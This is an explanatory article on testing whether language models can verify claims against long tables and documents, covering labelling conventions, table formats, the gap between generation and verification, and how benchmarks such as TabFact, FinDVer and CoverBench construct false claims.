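# Testing whether language models can verify claims against long tables and documents

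## What it means to verify a claim against tables and text

Claim verification means deciding whether a particular body of evidence supports a statement. Researchers call the statement the *claim*, the evidence the *grounding context* and the decision the *verdict*. The grounding context can be as short as a sentence, but the harder tests use long documents that mix tables and text, such as a company's annual report. Auditors, journal referees and fact-checkers verify claims by hand. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can attempt this too, and a model used this way is called a *verifier*.

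*CoverBench* (Jacovi, Ambar and colleagues, 2024) defines a claim as a falsifiable statement, which excludes questions, opinions and anything too vague to be proven false. By this definition, "Sales rose by more than 5%" is a claim but "Sales were healthy" is not.

### A worked example

Suppose a company's report contains this table:

| | 2024 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales ($m) | 412 | 388 |

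According to a note below the table, the 2023 figure excludes $14m from a unit that the 2024 figure includes. The claim to check is "Comparable sales rose by more than 5% in 2024."

With the table alone, the calculation is

$$\frac{412 - 388}{388} \approx 6.2\%$$

and the claim looks sound. But "comparable" means that both years cover the same business, and according to the note they do not. Adding the missing $14m to 2023 gives

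$$\frac{412 - 402}{402} \approx 2.5\%$$

so the evidence refutes the claim. Sales in 2024 would have had to pass $422.1m for it to hold. The first calculation used correct numbers and correct arithmetic, and a verifier that stopped there would have had a tidy justification for a wrong verdict.

The example counts the unit in both years, but a company could also make the years comparable by leaving the unit out of both. The evidence would then be insufficient to check the claim, because the note omits the unit's 2024 sales. The claim would be true if those sales were less than $4.6m and false otherwise. Anyone writing such a claim for a real test should state which definition it uses.

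### The formal statement and the labels

Zhao, Long and colleagues (2024), in *FinDVer*, a test built on financial filings, express the task as a choice of the most probable label. In slightly altered notation:

$$\hat{\ell} = \arg\max_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \; p(\ell \mid P, T, c)$$

Here *P* is the text, *T* the tables, *c* the claim and $\mathcal{L}$ the set of permitted labels. Given *P*, *T* and *c*, the verifier returns the most likely label in $\mathcal{L}$.

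In practice, evaluators rarely compute these probabilities. They send the model an instruction with the evidence and the claim, and take the label from its written reply. The instruction can be as short as "Verify the given claim against the provided table data", the baseline in *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026). A longer version tells the model to break the claim into its key pieces of information before picking a label.

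Some tests allow two labels, *entailed* (the evidence supports the claim) and *refuted* (the evidence contradicts it). Others add a third, *not enough information*. *The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, by Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues, describes a 2008 competition between inference programs and includes examples of the difference between *refuted* and *not enough information*. A report that falling food prices had pulled down British inflation contradicts the claim that food prices are on the increase. A report that Admiral Kuroyedov was in charge of the Russian navy during the Kursk submarine disaster does not show whether he caused it.

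The third label, not enough information, is hard to apply. *TabFact* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a set of claims about Wikipedia tables, left it out because annotators agreed on it poorly and easily confused it with refutation. Two related benchmarks disagree about how to label "Shakira is Canadian" when the evidence says only that she is a Colombian singer. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) told annotators to choose not enough information, since a person can hold two citizenships. Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021) found that verdict forced, so for *FEVEROUS* they asked annotators whether the claim would mislead someone who had found the evidence, and if it would, the label was refuted. Neither rule is wrong, but a model tuned to one will lose marks on the other, and such losses reflect a difference in convention more than a failure to understand the evidence.

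### Support is not truth

A verdict concerns the relation between the claim and the grounding context. If a report misprints 2024 sales of $421m as $412m, it still entails a claim that sales were $412m. *TRUE* (2022), which standardised eleven broadly similar datasets, requires a text to be faithful to its grounding text whether or not it is correct about the world. The reason is partly practical, since people's judgments about the world vary with their knowledge and beliefs, but two people with the same document in front of them can hope to agree. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) took a similar approach to human evaluation by having annotators judge whether an identified source supported what a model had written, including text written from tables.

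The rule cannot exclude outside knowledge altogether, since nobody could read a table without some. In the founding paper of the field, in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), Dagan, Glickman and Magnini assume common background knowledge and accept inferences that are very probable without being certain. In one of their examples, a text describes a shootout in May 1993 "that killed" a cardinal. The claim that he died in 1993 is labeled true, even though he could in theory have died of his wounds in 1994. A workable reading of the rule is that the verifier may use what it knows to interpret the evidence (what "comparable sales" means, how to compute a percentage) but not to supply facts that the evidence lacks.

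Models do not reliably base their verdicts only on the evidence supplied. The formula above conditions on the text and tables, but the model that produces the probabilities can also draw on what it learned in training. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. They gave models FEVER claims with sentences from Wikipedia, recorded each verdict and the sentences cited for it, then deleted those sentences and asked again, repeating the process four times. A verifier that depends on its evidence should switch to "not enough information" once that evidence is gone. After the first deletion, GPT-4o-mini retained 45% of its original accuracy and Llama-3.1-8B retained 56%.

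Some of that persistence is legitimate, because a document can state the same fact in several places and a model may cite only one of them. Repetition explains much less after four deletions, yet GPT-4o-mini still retained 22% and Llama 32%, against less than 2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. These models are small by the standards of late 2026 and the evidence was text only, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a frontier model handles a table. The gap between the models is more informative, because it shows that two verifiers with similar accuracy can depend on the evidence to quite different degrees.

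### A fixed context or an open search

In the sales example, the evidence came with the claim. Other tests supply only the claim and a large collection, and the verifier has to find the evidence first. Thorne and colleagues treat this search as the main difference between fact verification and earlier inference tasks. The search can be hard because the claim may not contain the words needed to find the evidence against it. One of their examples is the claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai". A sentence that calls Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island is enough to refute it, but the claim doesn't mention Hawaii.

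With a fixed context, a verdict of "not enough information" means that the document lacks the evidence to judge the claim, but with an open search it may only mean that the search failed. A fixed context is therefore a cleaner test of judgment, and most long-document tests use one. They may still include a step that searches within the document for a few passages and tables for the model to read, but all the evidence comes from that document.

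Researchers do not agree on what to call the two settings. Saha, Lakshmanan and Ng (2026), in *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents*, call them closed-domain and open-domain, and classify FinDVer as open-domain. Zhao and colleagues, who introduced FinDVer, describe it as context-grounded and contrast it with open-domain work.

### How a table reaches a language model

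Before a language model can process a text, software splits it into *tokens*, which are whole words or fragments of words. The *context window* is the largest number of tokens the model can handle at once. Morph's *LLM Context Window Comparison (2026)* (2026), a vendor's list from late November, gives the current Claude, GPT and Gemini models windows of about one million tokens. AI Toolbox, a third-party guide, estimates that this is roughly 555,000 English words on a recent Anthropic tokenizer. The filings in FinDVer average about 40,000 tokens, or around 4% of such a window. A single filing therefore fits easily, but that does not ensure that the model will use its contents accurately.

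A table on a page has two dimensions and a sequence of tokens has one. *Serialisation* is the step that writes the table out as a string. The sales table could become bar-separated rows, as in Markdown:

```
|            | 2024 | 2023 |
| Sales ($m) | 412  | 388  |
```

or a JSON record, which attaches a column name to every value:

```
[{"item": "Sales ($m)", "2024": 412, "2023": 388}]
```

HTML, the markup of web pages, is wordier, but it can record that one heading spans several columns. Markdown flattens such headings.

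How a table was converted to text once decided whether the method worked. Chen and colleagues fed TabFact tables to BERT, a small language model of the time. When they joined the cells with separator marks, accuracy on the test set was 50.4%, no better than guessing. When they wrote each row as a stilted sentence ("row one's game is 51; the date is February"), the same model reached 65.1%. Writing the sentences column by column instead of row by row lowered its accuracy by eight or nine points.

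With recent models, the differences between table formats have shrunk to a few points. *TeleTables* (2026), a test on telecom standards, found HTML best for most models, though Qwen2.5-32B scored only two points higher with it (85.6%, against 83.6% for both JSON and Markdown), and Markdown used 42% fewer tokens. In *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026), whose inputs included the text of financial documents as well as the tables, Markdown saved only 8–17% of tokens, with similar or slightly higher accuracy. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) compared HTML with a version of Markdown that preserves hierarchy and found that 7 of 11 agents did better with HTML, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 did substantially better with the Markdown.

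On long tables, repeating the column names in every row can help or hurt. *TABQAWORLD* (2026) attributes a slight advantage for JSON to this repetition, since in Markdown each new row is further from the header. But the repetition seems to hurt when a question requires an ordered computation down many rows. *LTEM* (2026) compared six formats and found that on tables with hierarchical headers, accuracy fell for all of them and their ranking depended more on the dataset. All five of these studies had models answer questions, not judge claims, so their findings apply to verification only by analogy. It is sensible to fix one format, report it, and try a second on a sample. If headings span columns, the format has to preserve that.

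In *chain of thought*, the model writes out its reasoning before it gives the verdict. In the sales example, it would list the two figures, quote the note, adjust the 2023 figure and then compare the result with 5%. This usually improves results, but not always. On FinDVer, with the whole document as input, it raised GPT-4o's score from 78.1% to 82.4%. Saha and colleagues found mixed results on SciTab, a set of claims about tables in scientific papers. On a scale from 0 to 1 that weights the labels equally, chain of thought raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's score from 0.40 to 0.49 but lowered a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's from 0.68 to 0.62.

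### Where the difficulty comes from

Saha and colleagues also work through a claim about a table from a mining company's sustainability report. The claim is that reused or recycled water accounted for 55.82% of the company's operational water use "across all years". The table has seven yearly columns and two blocks of rows, "All Operations" and "Mining Operations", with the same row names in each. The correct method is to take two rows from the first block, add up each one across the seven years, and divide the first total, 1,099,107 megalitres, by the second, 1,968,929. The result is 55.82%, so the table supports the claim.

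Small changes to that calculation can change the verdict. Using the rows in the second block gives 74.8%. Averaging the seven yearly percentages, which seems like a fair reading of "across all years", gives 55.76%, which is close enough to support the claim only if the test tolerates rounding. The model's reasoning, as printed in the paper, also contains an error. It states the correct total on one line but uses 1,999,107 in the division, which would give more than 100%, and still ends at 55.82%. The verdict alone would not reveal this error, whether the model or a typist made it.

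These two examples show most of the difficulties that researchers list. The verifier has to *find the evidence*, which may be a few rows in the water table or a one-line note pages away from the sales figures. Some claims need far more than one line. Checking that a country won the most gold medals requires every cell in the medal column. The verifier also has to *join table to text*, which means recognising that a sentence changes the meaning of a number. Aly and colleagues collected 24,667 sets of evidence that combine sentences with table cells, a little over a quarter of their total.

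The model then has to *calculate*, which can mean counting, summing, ranking or taking percentages. It can choose the right operation and still get the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues read through 75 of GPT-4o's mistakes and list faulty numerical reasoning and faulty computation as separate kinds of error.

The verifier must also *combine steps*, because a single sentence can contain several assertions. A TabFact claim that an election table lists five candidates, two Democrats and three Republicans, requires three counts. To support a claim, the verifier must confirm every part of it, but one false part is enough to refute it. A verifier that skips parts will therefore tend to err by accepting false claims.

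*Domain knowledge* is the hardest requirement to set limits on. A reader who does not know what "comparable" means in company reporting has no reason to look for the note. Some FinDVer claims require accounting knowledge that the filing does not contain. This is in tension with the rule that only the grounding context counts, although most of that knowledge is used to interpret the figures, not to replace them.

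### From single sentences to long documents

The task grew out of *recognising textual entailment*, a competition that Dagan, Glickman and Magnini started in 2005. A program received a text, typically one sentence, and a shorter hypothesis, and had to decide whether a person would infer the hypothesis from the text. The labels in 2005 were true and false, and the main task adopted the three-way verdict in 2008. By 2011, the year of *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, systems in the main task had to make these inferences within a corpus of documents. FEVER, released in 2018, held 185,445 claims, compared with 106 in a set that Vlachos and Riedel had drawn from fact-checking websites in 2014. Systems had to search the introductions of Wikipedia articles and return the sentences that justified a verdict. Thorne and colleagues' best system gave the right label with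 the right evidence for 31.87% of claims.

TabFact brought tables into claim verification, pairing 118,275 statements with 16,573 Wikipedia tables. Chen and colleagues limited the tables to under 50 rows and 10 columns and filtered out overly complicated ones. In 2021, FEVEROUS combined text and tables, with 87,026 claims that rest on sentences, table cells or both, and it kept the multi-level headers that TabFact had avoided. Large language models then changed how people build verifiers. A survey by Dmonte, Oruche and colleagues (2026), *Claim Verification in the Age of Large Language Models*, describes systems that use retrieval, prompting and fine-tuning. From 2024, FinDVer tested claims against whole financial filings, and CoverBench gathered difficult claims from nine existing datasets. *ClaimDB* (2026) uses databases with millions of records, too many for a model to check a claim by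 reading all the evidence.

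## Why verification is tested separately from generation

Six of the nine datasets behind CoverBench are question-answering tests, in which a model reads the evidence and produces the answer itself. Researchers call this *generation*, whether the output is a number or a whole report. Verification is tested separately because skill at generation may not guarantee skill at verification. A model that can work out from a filing how much sales rose may still misjudge a claim that they rose by more than 5%. Decent arguments and some experiments support this distinction, though almost none of the experiments involve documents with tables.

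### Arguments for two abilities

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) suggests that verifying differs from generating much as recognition differs from recall in human memory. People find it easier to recognize a name in a list than to recall it unprompted. Similarly, a verifier only has to choose between "true" and "false", while a model that answers a question has to build the answer token by token from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more, and an early mistake can make everything after it wrong.

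Generation and verification also differ formally, as *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) explains. Many questions have several correct answers. If ten units in a table made a loss, a model asked to name one has to split its probability among them, and might give each about 10%. When asked whether a particular one of those units made a loss, the model can give "yes" a probability near 100%, and can do so for all ten. A low probability of generating an answer is therefore a poor guide to whether the model would accept it.

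In an extreme case, a model can verify solutions accurately but be unable to generate any. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports training a language model with a billion parameters to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The model learned to tell valid routes from invalid ones accurately but never produced a valid route, even for the networks in its training set.

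These arguments apply only partly to documents. When the filing is in the input, the model has to find the sales figure rather than recall it, and that task is much the same for a question and for a claim. The claim also provides a hint, because it names the item, the year and a candidate value, but the hint can mislead. In the sales example, a verifier looking for "more than 5%" has good reason to stop at the first calculation, which gives 6.2%.

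Jacovi and colleagues argue that verifiers "can—and should—be held to a higher standard" than models that answer the original questions, because a verifier chooses between two labels and has everything it needs in a bounded context. The claim that verifiers can meet a higher standard assumes that checking is easier than answering, which is doubtful for many claims about tables. It is easier to defend the claim that they should, because people use a verifier to catch another model's errors, and a verifier that fails on the same items as that model won't catch them.

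The argument for separate testing that matters most for long documents comes from *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026), which tests whether models can find numerical inconsistencies in financial statements. Answering a question takes one correct result, but verifying a set of statements means checking many linked constraints, such as whether assets equal liabilities plus equity and whether net income agrees from one statement to the next. The model must also avoid flagging sound statements. Ordinary question answering doesn't test this, because the question presumes there is something to report. In nine of Panda's fourteen complete runs, models flagged at least 95% of the clean statements. Panda's task doesn't give models a claim to check, but the same point applies to claims, since a verifier that rejects all of them is useless even though it catches every false one.

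### Is checking easier than answering?

Many researchers assume that checking an answer is easier than producing one. In the textbook case, factorisation, finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state this belief for language models in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, where they say that models may struggle to produce a correct solution but still recognise one.

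With tables, it depends on the claim. Suppose a table lists the profit margins of 40 business units, one per row.

| Claim | Margins needed to confirm it | Margins needed to refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit X's margin was 31% | 1 | 1 |
| Unit X had the highest margin | 40 | 2 |
| At least one unit made a loss | 1 | 40 |
| The average of the 40 margins was 27.5% | 40 | 40 |

A verifier needs only two cells to refute the claim that unit X had the highest margin, X's own margin and any higher one. Confirming the claim requires reading all 40 rows, as does answering "Which unit had the highest margin?" To check the average, the verifier has to add up the 40 margins and see whether they total 1,100. Computing the average from scratch requires the same sum, so knowing the proposed answer saves only the final division.

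Even the two-cell refutation is less of a bargain than it looks, because the verifier still has to find the second cell. If *k* units beat X and the verifier reads the other 39 rows in random order, it will on average meet the first of them at row

$$\frac{40}{k+1}$$

That is the 4th row if X ranks tenth, but the 20th if X ranks second. So a claim that is only just false can take a lot of reading to refute. (A language model takes in the whole table at once, so row counts are only a rough measure of how hard the task is for it.)

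*Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) reports such a pattern for claims about very large tables of OECD economic statistics. The system seemed to handle false claims more easily than true ones. The proposed explanation is that any contradicting evidence is enough to refute a false claim, even if it comes from different data than the claim did.

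Some evidence for the common belief that verification is easier than generation comes from advanced mathematics. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three frontier models wrote solutions and then judged their own steps, and human annotators marked both. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a verifier that approved every step would score the same as the solver, and one that rejected every step would score higher if more than half of the steps were wrong.

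### Facts that models recognise before they can state them

Davidson and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison, although it concerns facts that models have memorised. They invented 150 facts, for example that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, so that none could have appeared in a model's earlier training data. They then trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each fact. After each pass through the data, they tested every fact by asking the model a question ("What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?") and by asking it to accept or reject a candidate answer. They asked both whether the candidate was correct and whether it was incorrect, so that a model could not score well by always answering yes.

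All the models learned to verify the invented facts before they could state them. For part of the training, verification was well above chance while generation was close to zero. The gap generally closed with more training, though the smallest Phi-4 model kept one throughout. The researchers then continued training on about 1,000 unrelated sentences. The models soon lost the ability to state the facts, but their verification accuracy declined slowly and levelled off well above their generation accuracy.

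In a third phase, the researchers rewrote the training sentences to change the answers, so that, for example, a different drug cured the disease. The models gave the new answer when asked a question, but they accepted both the old and new answers when asked to judge whether an answer was correct, since they had not been trained that the old one was wrong. This could matter for financial documents because companies restate past figures, and a verifier that relies on memory might accept a number that has been replaced in the filing it is checking against.

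To see whether commercial models behave the same way, Davidson and colleagues tested the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families on S&P 500 closing prices, NBA scores and winning lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. The false candidates were near misses, such as a closing price within 2% of the real one. The scores below are averages over the three datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | States the right answer | Accepts true candidates | Rejects false candidates | Verification average |
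| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

Every model scored higher at verification than at generation, but these averages alone are no evidence that the models recognise facts they cannot recall. Random guessing would score 0.50 at verification and almost nothing at generation. A model that knew 45% of the answers and guessed at the rest would average 0.45 + 0.55/2 = 0.725 at verification, and GPT 5.4 scored 0.73. The same calculation comes within about 0.02 of the actual verification score for every model except GPT 5.4 nano, which scored below 0.50.

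The detailed results are better evidence than the overall averages. On NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, which would predict a verification average of 75%. It accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones, an average of 84%. If two people disagreed about the score of such a game and one was right, the model would accept only the correct score 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. This difference probably doesn't show in the overall averages because the models did so badly on the lottery, where GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false result in 40% of cases.

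There was little or no gap for facts that had appeared often enough in the models' training. On stock-market data, both families exceeded 90% accuracy. *Mind the Gap* (2025), an earlier study of how models improve themselves, found no gap on Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries. Davidson and colleagues think this is the same effect, because the answers had appeared often enough in training for the model to state them. That is plausible, but nobody knows how often they had appeared.

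More reasoning did not close the gap between generation and verification where it existed. Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium left generation almost unchanged and mainly made the GPT models accept more candidates, whether true or false. GPT 5.4 mini's acceptance of true candidates rose from 71% to 91%, but its rejection of false ones fell from 54% to 43%.

The study shows that models can learn to verify facts before they learn to generate them. It covers only single-step facts, and the models had no documents, so it cannot show that checking a claim against a filing is easier than answering a question about the filing.

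### Models that answer better than they judge

Older work appears to point the other way. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that models, unlike people, learn to produce expert-looking output more readily than to understand it. Researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and human workers on 13 language datasets, each in two forms, one requiring a written response and the other a choice from a list. On 10 of the 13, at least one model did better than people at writing but worse at choosing. GPT-4 picked the right summary every time when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

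The hypothesis, however, is that a model understands less than a person who writes equally well. This could be true even of a model that judges better than it writes. In the paper's image tests, the programs that made pictures succeeded less often than the programs that had to pick out the right one.

*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Kim et al., 2024) compared the two abilities more directly. Three models each answered 905 trivia questions and graded answers from the other two and from a weaker model, Vicuna-13b. GPT-4 answered 88% correctly and graded 80% correctly, while GPT-3.5 scored 79% and 62%. PaLM-2 was the exception. It scored higher at grading (70%) than at answering (66%), because most of the answers were right and it approved nearly all of them. On questions it had itself answered correctly, it rejected only 51 of 313 wrong answers (16%), compared with 80% for GPT-4.

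More recent experiments have looked at training. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (a different team from the one behind TabFact), trained three small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics in two ways. One rewarded correct solutions and the other rewarded correct verdicts on the model's own solutions. They then tested how well each model judged another model's solutions:

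| Parameters | Before training | After training to solve | After training to verify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

They conclude that learning to solve problems does not bring a matching improvement in verification. Results from the two smaller models support this, but the largest model's verification improved nearly as much from training to solve as from training to verify. The reverse effect was more consistent, with models trained only to verify solving problems about as well as those trained to solve them.

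Models can also rank differently on the two tasks. *UQ* (2025), a benchmark of questions without known answers, found that the stronger answerer is not always the stronger validator, citing OpenAI's o3 as a better validator than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Within individual models, *RankAlign* (2025) found only low correlations between how likely a model was to generate an answer and how likely it was to judge the same answer correct. Some of that mismatch is expected, because correct answers compete with one another for probability only in generation.

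The two abilities are still related. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) tested 15 models as both solvers and verifiers on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning. Models that solved more problems were generally better at verifying. On problems of medium difficulty, verification improved roughly linearly with solving ability. On easy problems it stayed flat, and on the hardest it improved only above a threshold of solving ability. Verifiers accepted correct answers more reliably on easy problems, but their ability to reject wrong answers had no clear relation to difficulty.

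It is plausible that verification and generation rely on many of the same skills, such as reading and arithmetic, and that a model's tendency to say yes varies separately. That would explain why scores on the two tasks tend to rise together, and why a model like PaLM-2 can answer questions well but still be poor at judging answers to them.

### The same items as questions and as claims

The cleanest way to compare the two abilities is to use the same items for both. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways...*, did this with 300 school mathematics problems and 300 deduction puzzles. Five models met each problem as an open question and as a proposed answer to call true or false. These are the results of four of them on the deduction puzzles:

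| Model | Open question | Proposed answer is true | Proposed answer is false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 68% | 97% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53% | 16% | 93% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54% | 77% | 88% |
| Gemma 7B | 36% | 99% | 19% |

GPT-3.5 rejected almost everything and Gemma accepted almost everything, so we can learn little about the puzzles from their verdicts. On the same puzzles, GPT-4o judged worse than its own answers implied, while Llama judged better. GPT-4o solved 82% of the puzzles and would have averaged 91% on the verdicts if it had guessed on the rest, but it averaged only 82%. The same calculation gives 77% for Llama, which averaged 83%.

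The choice of false answers also matters. GPT-4o rejected 97% of the false answers to the mathematics problems, but the researchers had picked random numbers with as many digits as the correct answer, and a model can reject many of those without solving the problem. A false claim about a filing may be harder to reject, because its only error may come from one misread footnote.

Neither set of problems contains tables. *AraTable* (2025) includes both questions and claims about Arabic tables. On tables from Wikipedia, DeepSeek-V3 scored 96% on direct look-up questions, 59% on questions that need reasoning and 82% on claims. But the questions and claims are not known to match item for item, so the difference might reflect easier claims.

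No published study seems to have given the same models the same table-and-text items both as questions and as claims, so it is still a hypothesis that the two abilities are independent for documents of this kind. The experiment would not be hard to run, because CoverBench includes claims converted from questions about financial reports, and the original questions still exist. One could give a model each document with the question, then with a true claim, then with a false one, and check whether the model's wrong verdicts are on items whose questions it also got wrong. If nearly all of them were, a question-answering score would provide most of the information in a verification score, and the separate test would mainly be useful for measuring false alarms.

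### Who depends on the ability

*Model judges* are language models that grade the output of other models, usually because human graders are slow and expensive. They tend to be too generous. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models checked labels that language models had produced. All 14 correctly recognised about 58% of the valid labels but only 2% of the invalid ones, and 26% of the invalid labels were accepted by all 14. Adding similar judges would not catch that last group. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers had more trouble detecting the errors of strong models than those of weak ones, which is a reason to expect the problem to persist as models improve.

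Detectors of unsupported output also verify claims, but on a finer scale. They treat each sentence of a summary or report as a claim and its source as the grounding context, and they flag the sentences that the source doesn't support. If the source is an annual report, the detector has to cope with the difficulties of tables and footnotes.

Some systems have the model check its own work, but a model may approve its own mistakes. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten frontier models by having each produce something with a stated property and then judge whether it had that property. Agreement between the two steps varied widely. On a set of medical cases, the more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This is a correlation across ten models and may not hold elsewhere, but it is a reason not to treat a model's approval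 of its own report as a check.

Verification errors can do the most lasting damage when a verifier is used to train a model. When a model learns mathematics, a simple program can compare its final answer with the known one and reward a match. When a model learns to write reports on company filings, there is usually no answer key, so a verifier would have to supply the reward. Each false statement the verifier accepted would train the model to write more statements like it.

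Feng and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems without an answer key. Three small models answered each problem in turn, and the last, which had seen the others' attempts, supplied the reference answer. Accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points, depending on the benchmark, while the gap between generating and verifying shrank by 26–40%. The gains levelled off over repeated rounds, as one would expect if the method works by closing that gap. For claims like the 40-row average, where checking takes the same work as answering, there may be little gap to exploit.

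## Making true and false claims and fixing their labels

A verification test needs both true and false claims, and false ones are harder to find. A company's annual report contains hundreds of statements that its tables support and should contain none that they contradict. Researchers therefore have to create the false claims themselves, and the method they choose affects the test's difficulty and the reliability of its labels.

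### Four ways to make a false claim

In the sales example, the evidence supports the claim "Comparable sales rose by 2.5% in 2024". Each of the four common methods would turn this into something false in its own way:

| Method | Possible result |
| --- | --- |
| A person alters the true claim | "Comparable sales fell by 2.5% in 2024" |
| A model answers the question and gets it wrong | "Comparable sales rose by 6.2% in 2024" |
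| A model that knows the answer writes a false claim | "Comparable sales rose by more than 4% in 2024" |
| A program changes a number in the table by 2% | 2024 sales of $420.24m, where the report has $412m |

Altering true claims by hand gives fairly reliable labels, because the writer starts from a claim that the evidence supports and knows exactly what has changed. Financial experts made FinDVer's refuted claims this way, as Zhao and colleagues describe. But people take shortcuts. In *SCITAB*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2023) examined 100 random refuted claims from SciFact, an older test based on scientific abstracts, and found that 85 had been made simply by adding a word such as "not". A verifier could label most of those correctly without reading the evidence.

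Chen and colleagues built TabFact, a 2019 set of claims about Wikipedia tables, by hiring workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They paid $0.45 for five simple statements about single rows, or $0.75 for five statements that combined several rows. Workers then rewrote the true statements as false ones, with instructions to keep the length and style and avoid "not" and "never". A further round of checks removed about 18% of the true statements and 27% of the false ones.

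These precautions worked, since true and false statements had the same average length, and a BERT model that saw the statements without their tables labelled 50.5% of them correctly, which is about chance. Five workers relabelled each of 1,000 statements, and their agreement was 0.75 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If the two labels are equally common, this means that any two workers agree about 87.5% of the time. The higher pay also led to harder claims. The best BERT model with access to the tables scored 79% on the simple statements and 58% on the complex ones. TabFact is no longer much of a challenge, as *Thucy* (Theologitis and Suciu, 2025) reports 94.3% accuracy for a system of several cooperating agents, while people scored 92.1% on a smaller sample in 2019.

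Lu and colleagues saved labour by asking InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, to reverse the meaning of 872 claims from computer-science papers with as few changes as possible. Students then checked the results. The false claims were more varied than SciFact's. In a sample of 60, 42% gave a wrong calculation result and a third used the wrong approximation word.

The second method collects models' own wrong answers, so its false claims contain errors that models really make. The 6.2% in the table comes from correct arithmetic on correct figures, and a person inventing a false claim might not think of it. A verifier that will check other models' reports has to catch errors like these.

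A model that is given the answer can write any number of claims, as GPT-5 did for *ClaimDB* from the results of database queries. The labels are usually right because the model doesn't have to work out the answer, but the false claims may be easier to reject than natural errors.

Changing numbers by a set amount lets researchers measure how large an error must be before a verifier notices it, but a changed number can look out of place. When Panda altered figures in financial statements by 0.5% to 20%, one model caught every error when the altered figures were left unrounded, but only 79% when they were rounded. The $420.24m above would also stand out in a table of whole millions.

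### Building CoverBench

Jacovi and colleagues used the second method for much of CoverBench. They started with eleven existing datasets that require complex reasoning, dropped two after manual inspection, and picked the harder items where they could. For example, FinQA includes the calculation behind each answer, so they took only questions whose calculations had at least two steps. They also hand-picked TabFact claims that depend on several cells.

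| Source | Evidence | Where the false claims come from | Average tokens | Share of items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FinQA | Financial reports | Models' wrong answers | 1,252 | 16.0% |
| MultiHiertt | Longer financial reports | Models' wrong answers | 4,829 | 8.2% |
| HybridQA | Wikipedia tables and text | Models' wrong answers | 19,297 | 5.9% |
| QRData | Statistical data | Models' wrong answers | 5,512 | 5.5% |
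| TACT | Short texts from many fields | Models' wrong answers | 314 | 4.4% |
| FEVEROUS | Wikipedia pages | The source itself | 5,204 | 16.5% |
| TabFact | Wikipedia tables | The source itself | 1,239 | 15.3% |
| ContractNLI | Non-disclosure agreements | The source itself | 2,572 | 12.1% |
| PubMedQA | Medical abstracts | The source, or the opposite answer | 360 | 16.2% |

Next, they turned each question and its answer into a statement. For example, "How much did sales rise?" and "6%" would become "Sales rose by 6%". Language models wrote most of these statements, and people checked all of them and rewrote the wrong ones.

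Five of the sources had questions with correct answers but no false claims. To produce false claims, Jacovi and colleagues had three models (GPT-4o, Mixtral-8x7B and the much smaller Gemma-1.1-7B) answer the questions. They compared the text of each answer with the reference answer, with numbers in a standard form, and also asked Mixtral whether the two were equivalent. An answer could become a false claim only if it failed both checks. In the finished test, Mixtral supplied 48.8% of these claims, GPT-4o 28.8% and Gemma 22.4%.

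CoverBench also puts each table in a random format (HTML, JSON or Markdown), except for the FEVEROUS tables, which keep their original markup. A CoverBench score is therefore an average over formats and doesn't show how well a model handles any particular one.

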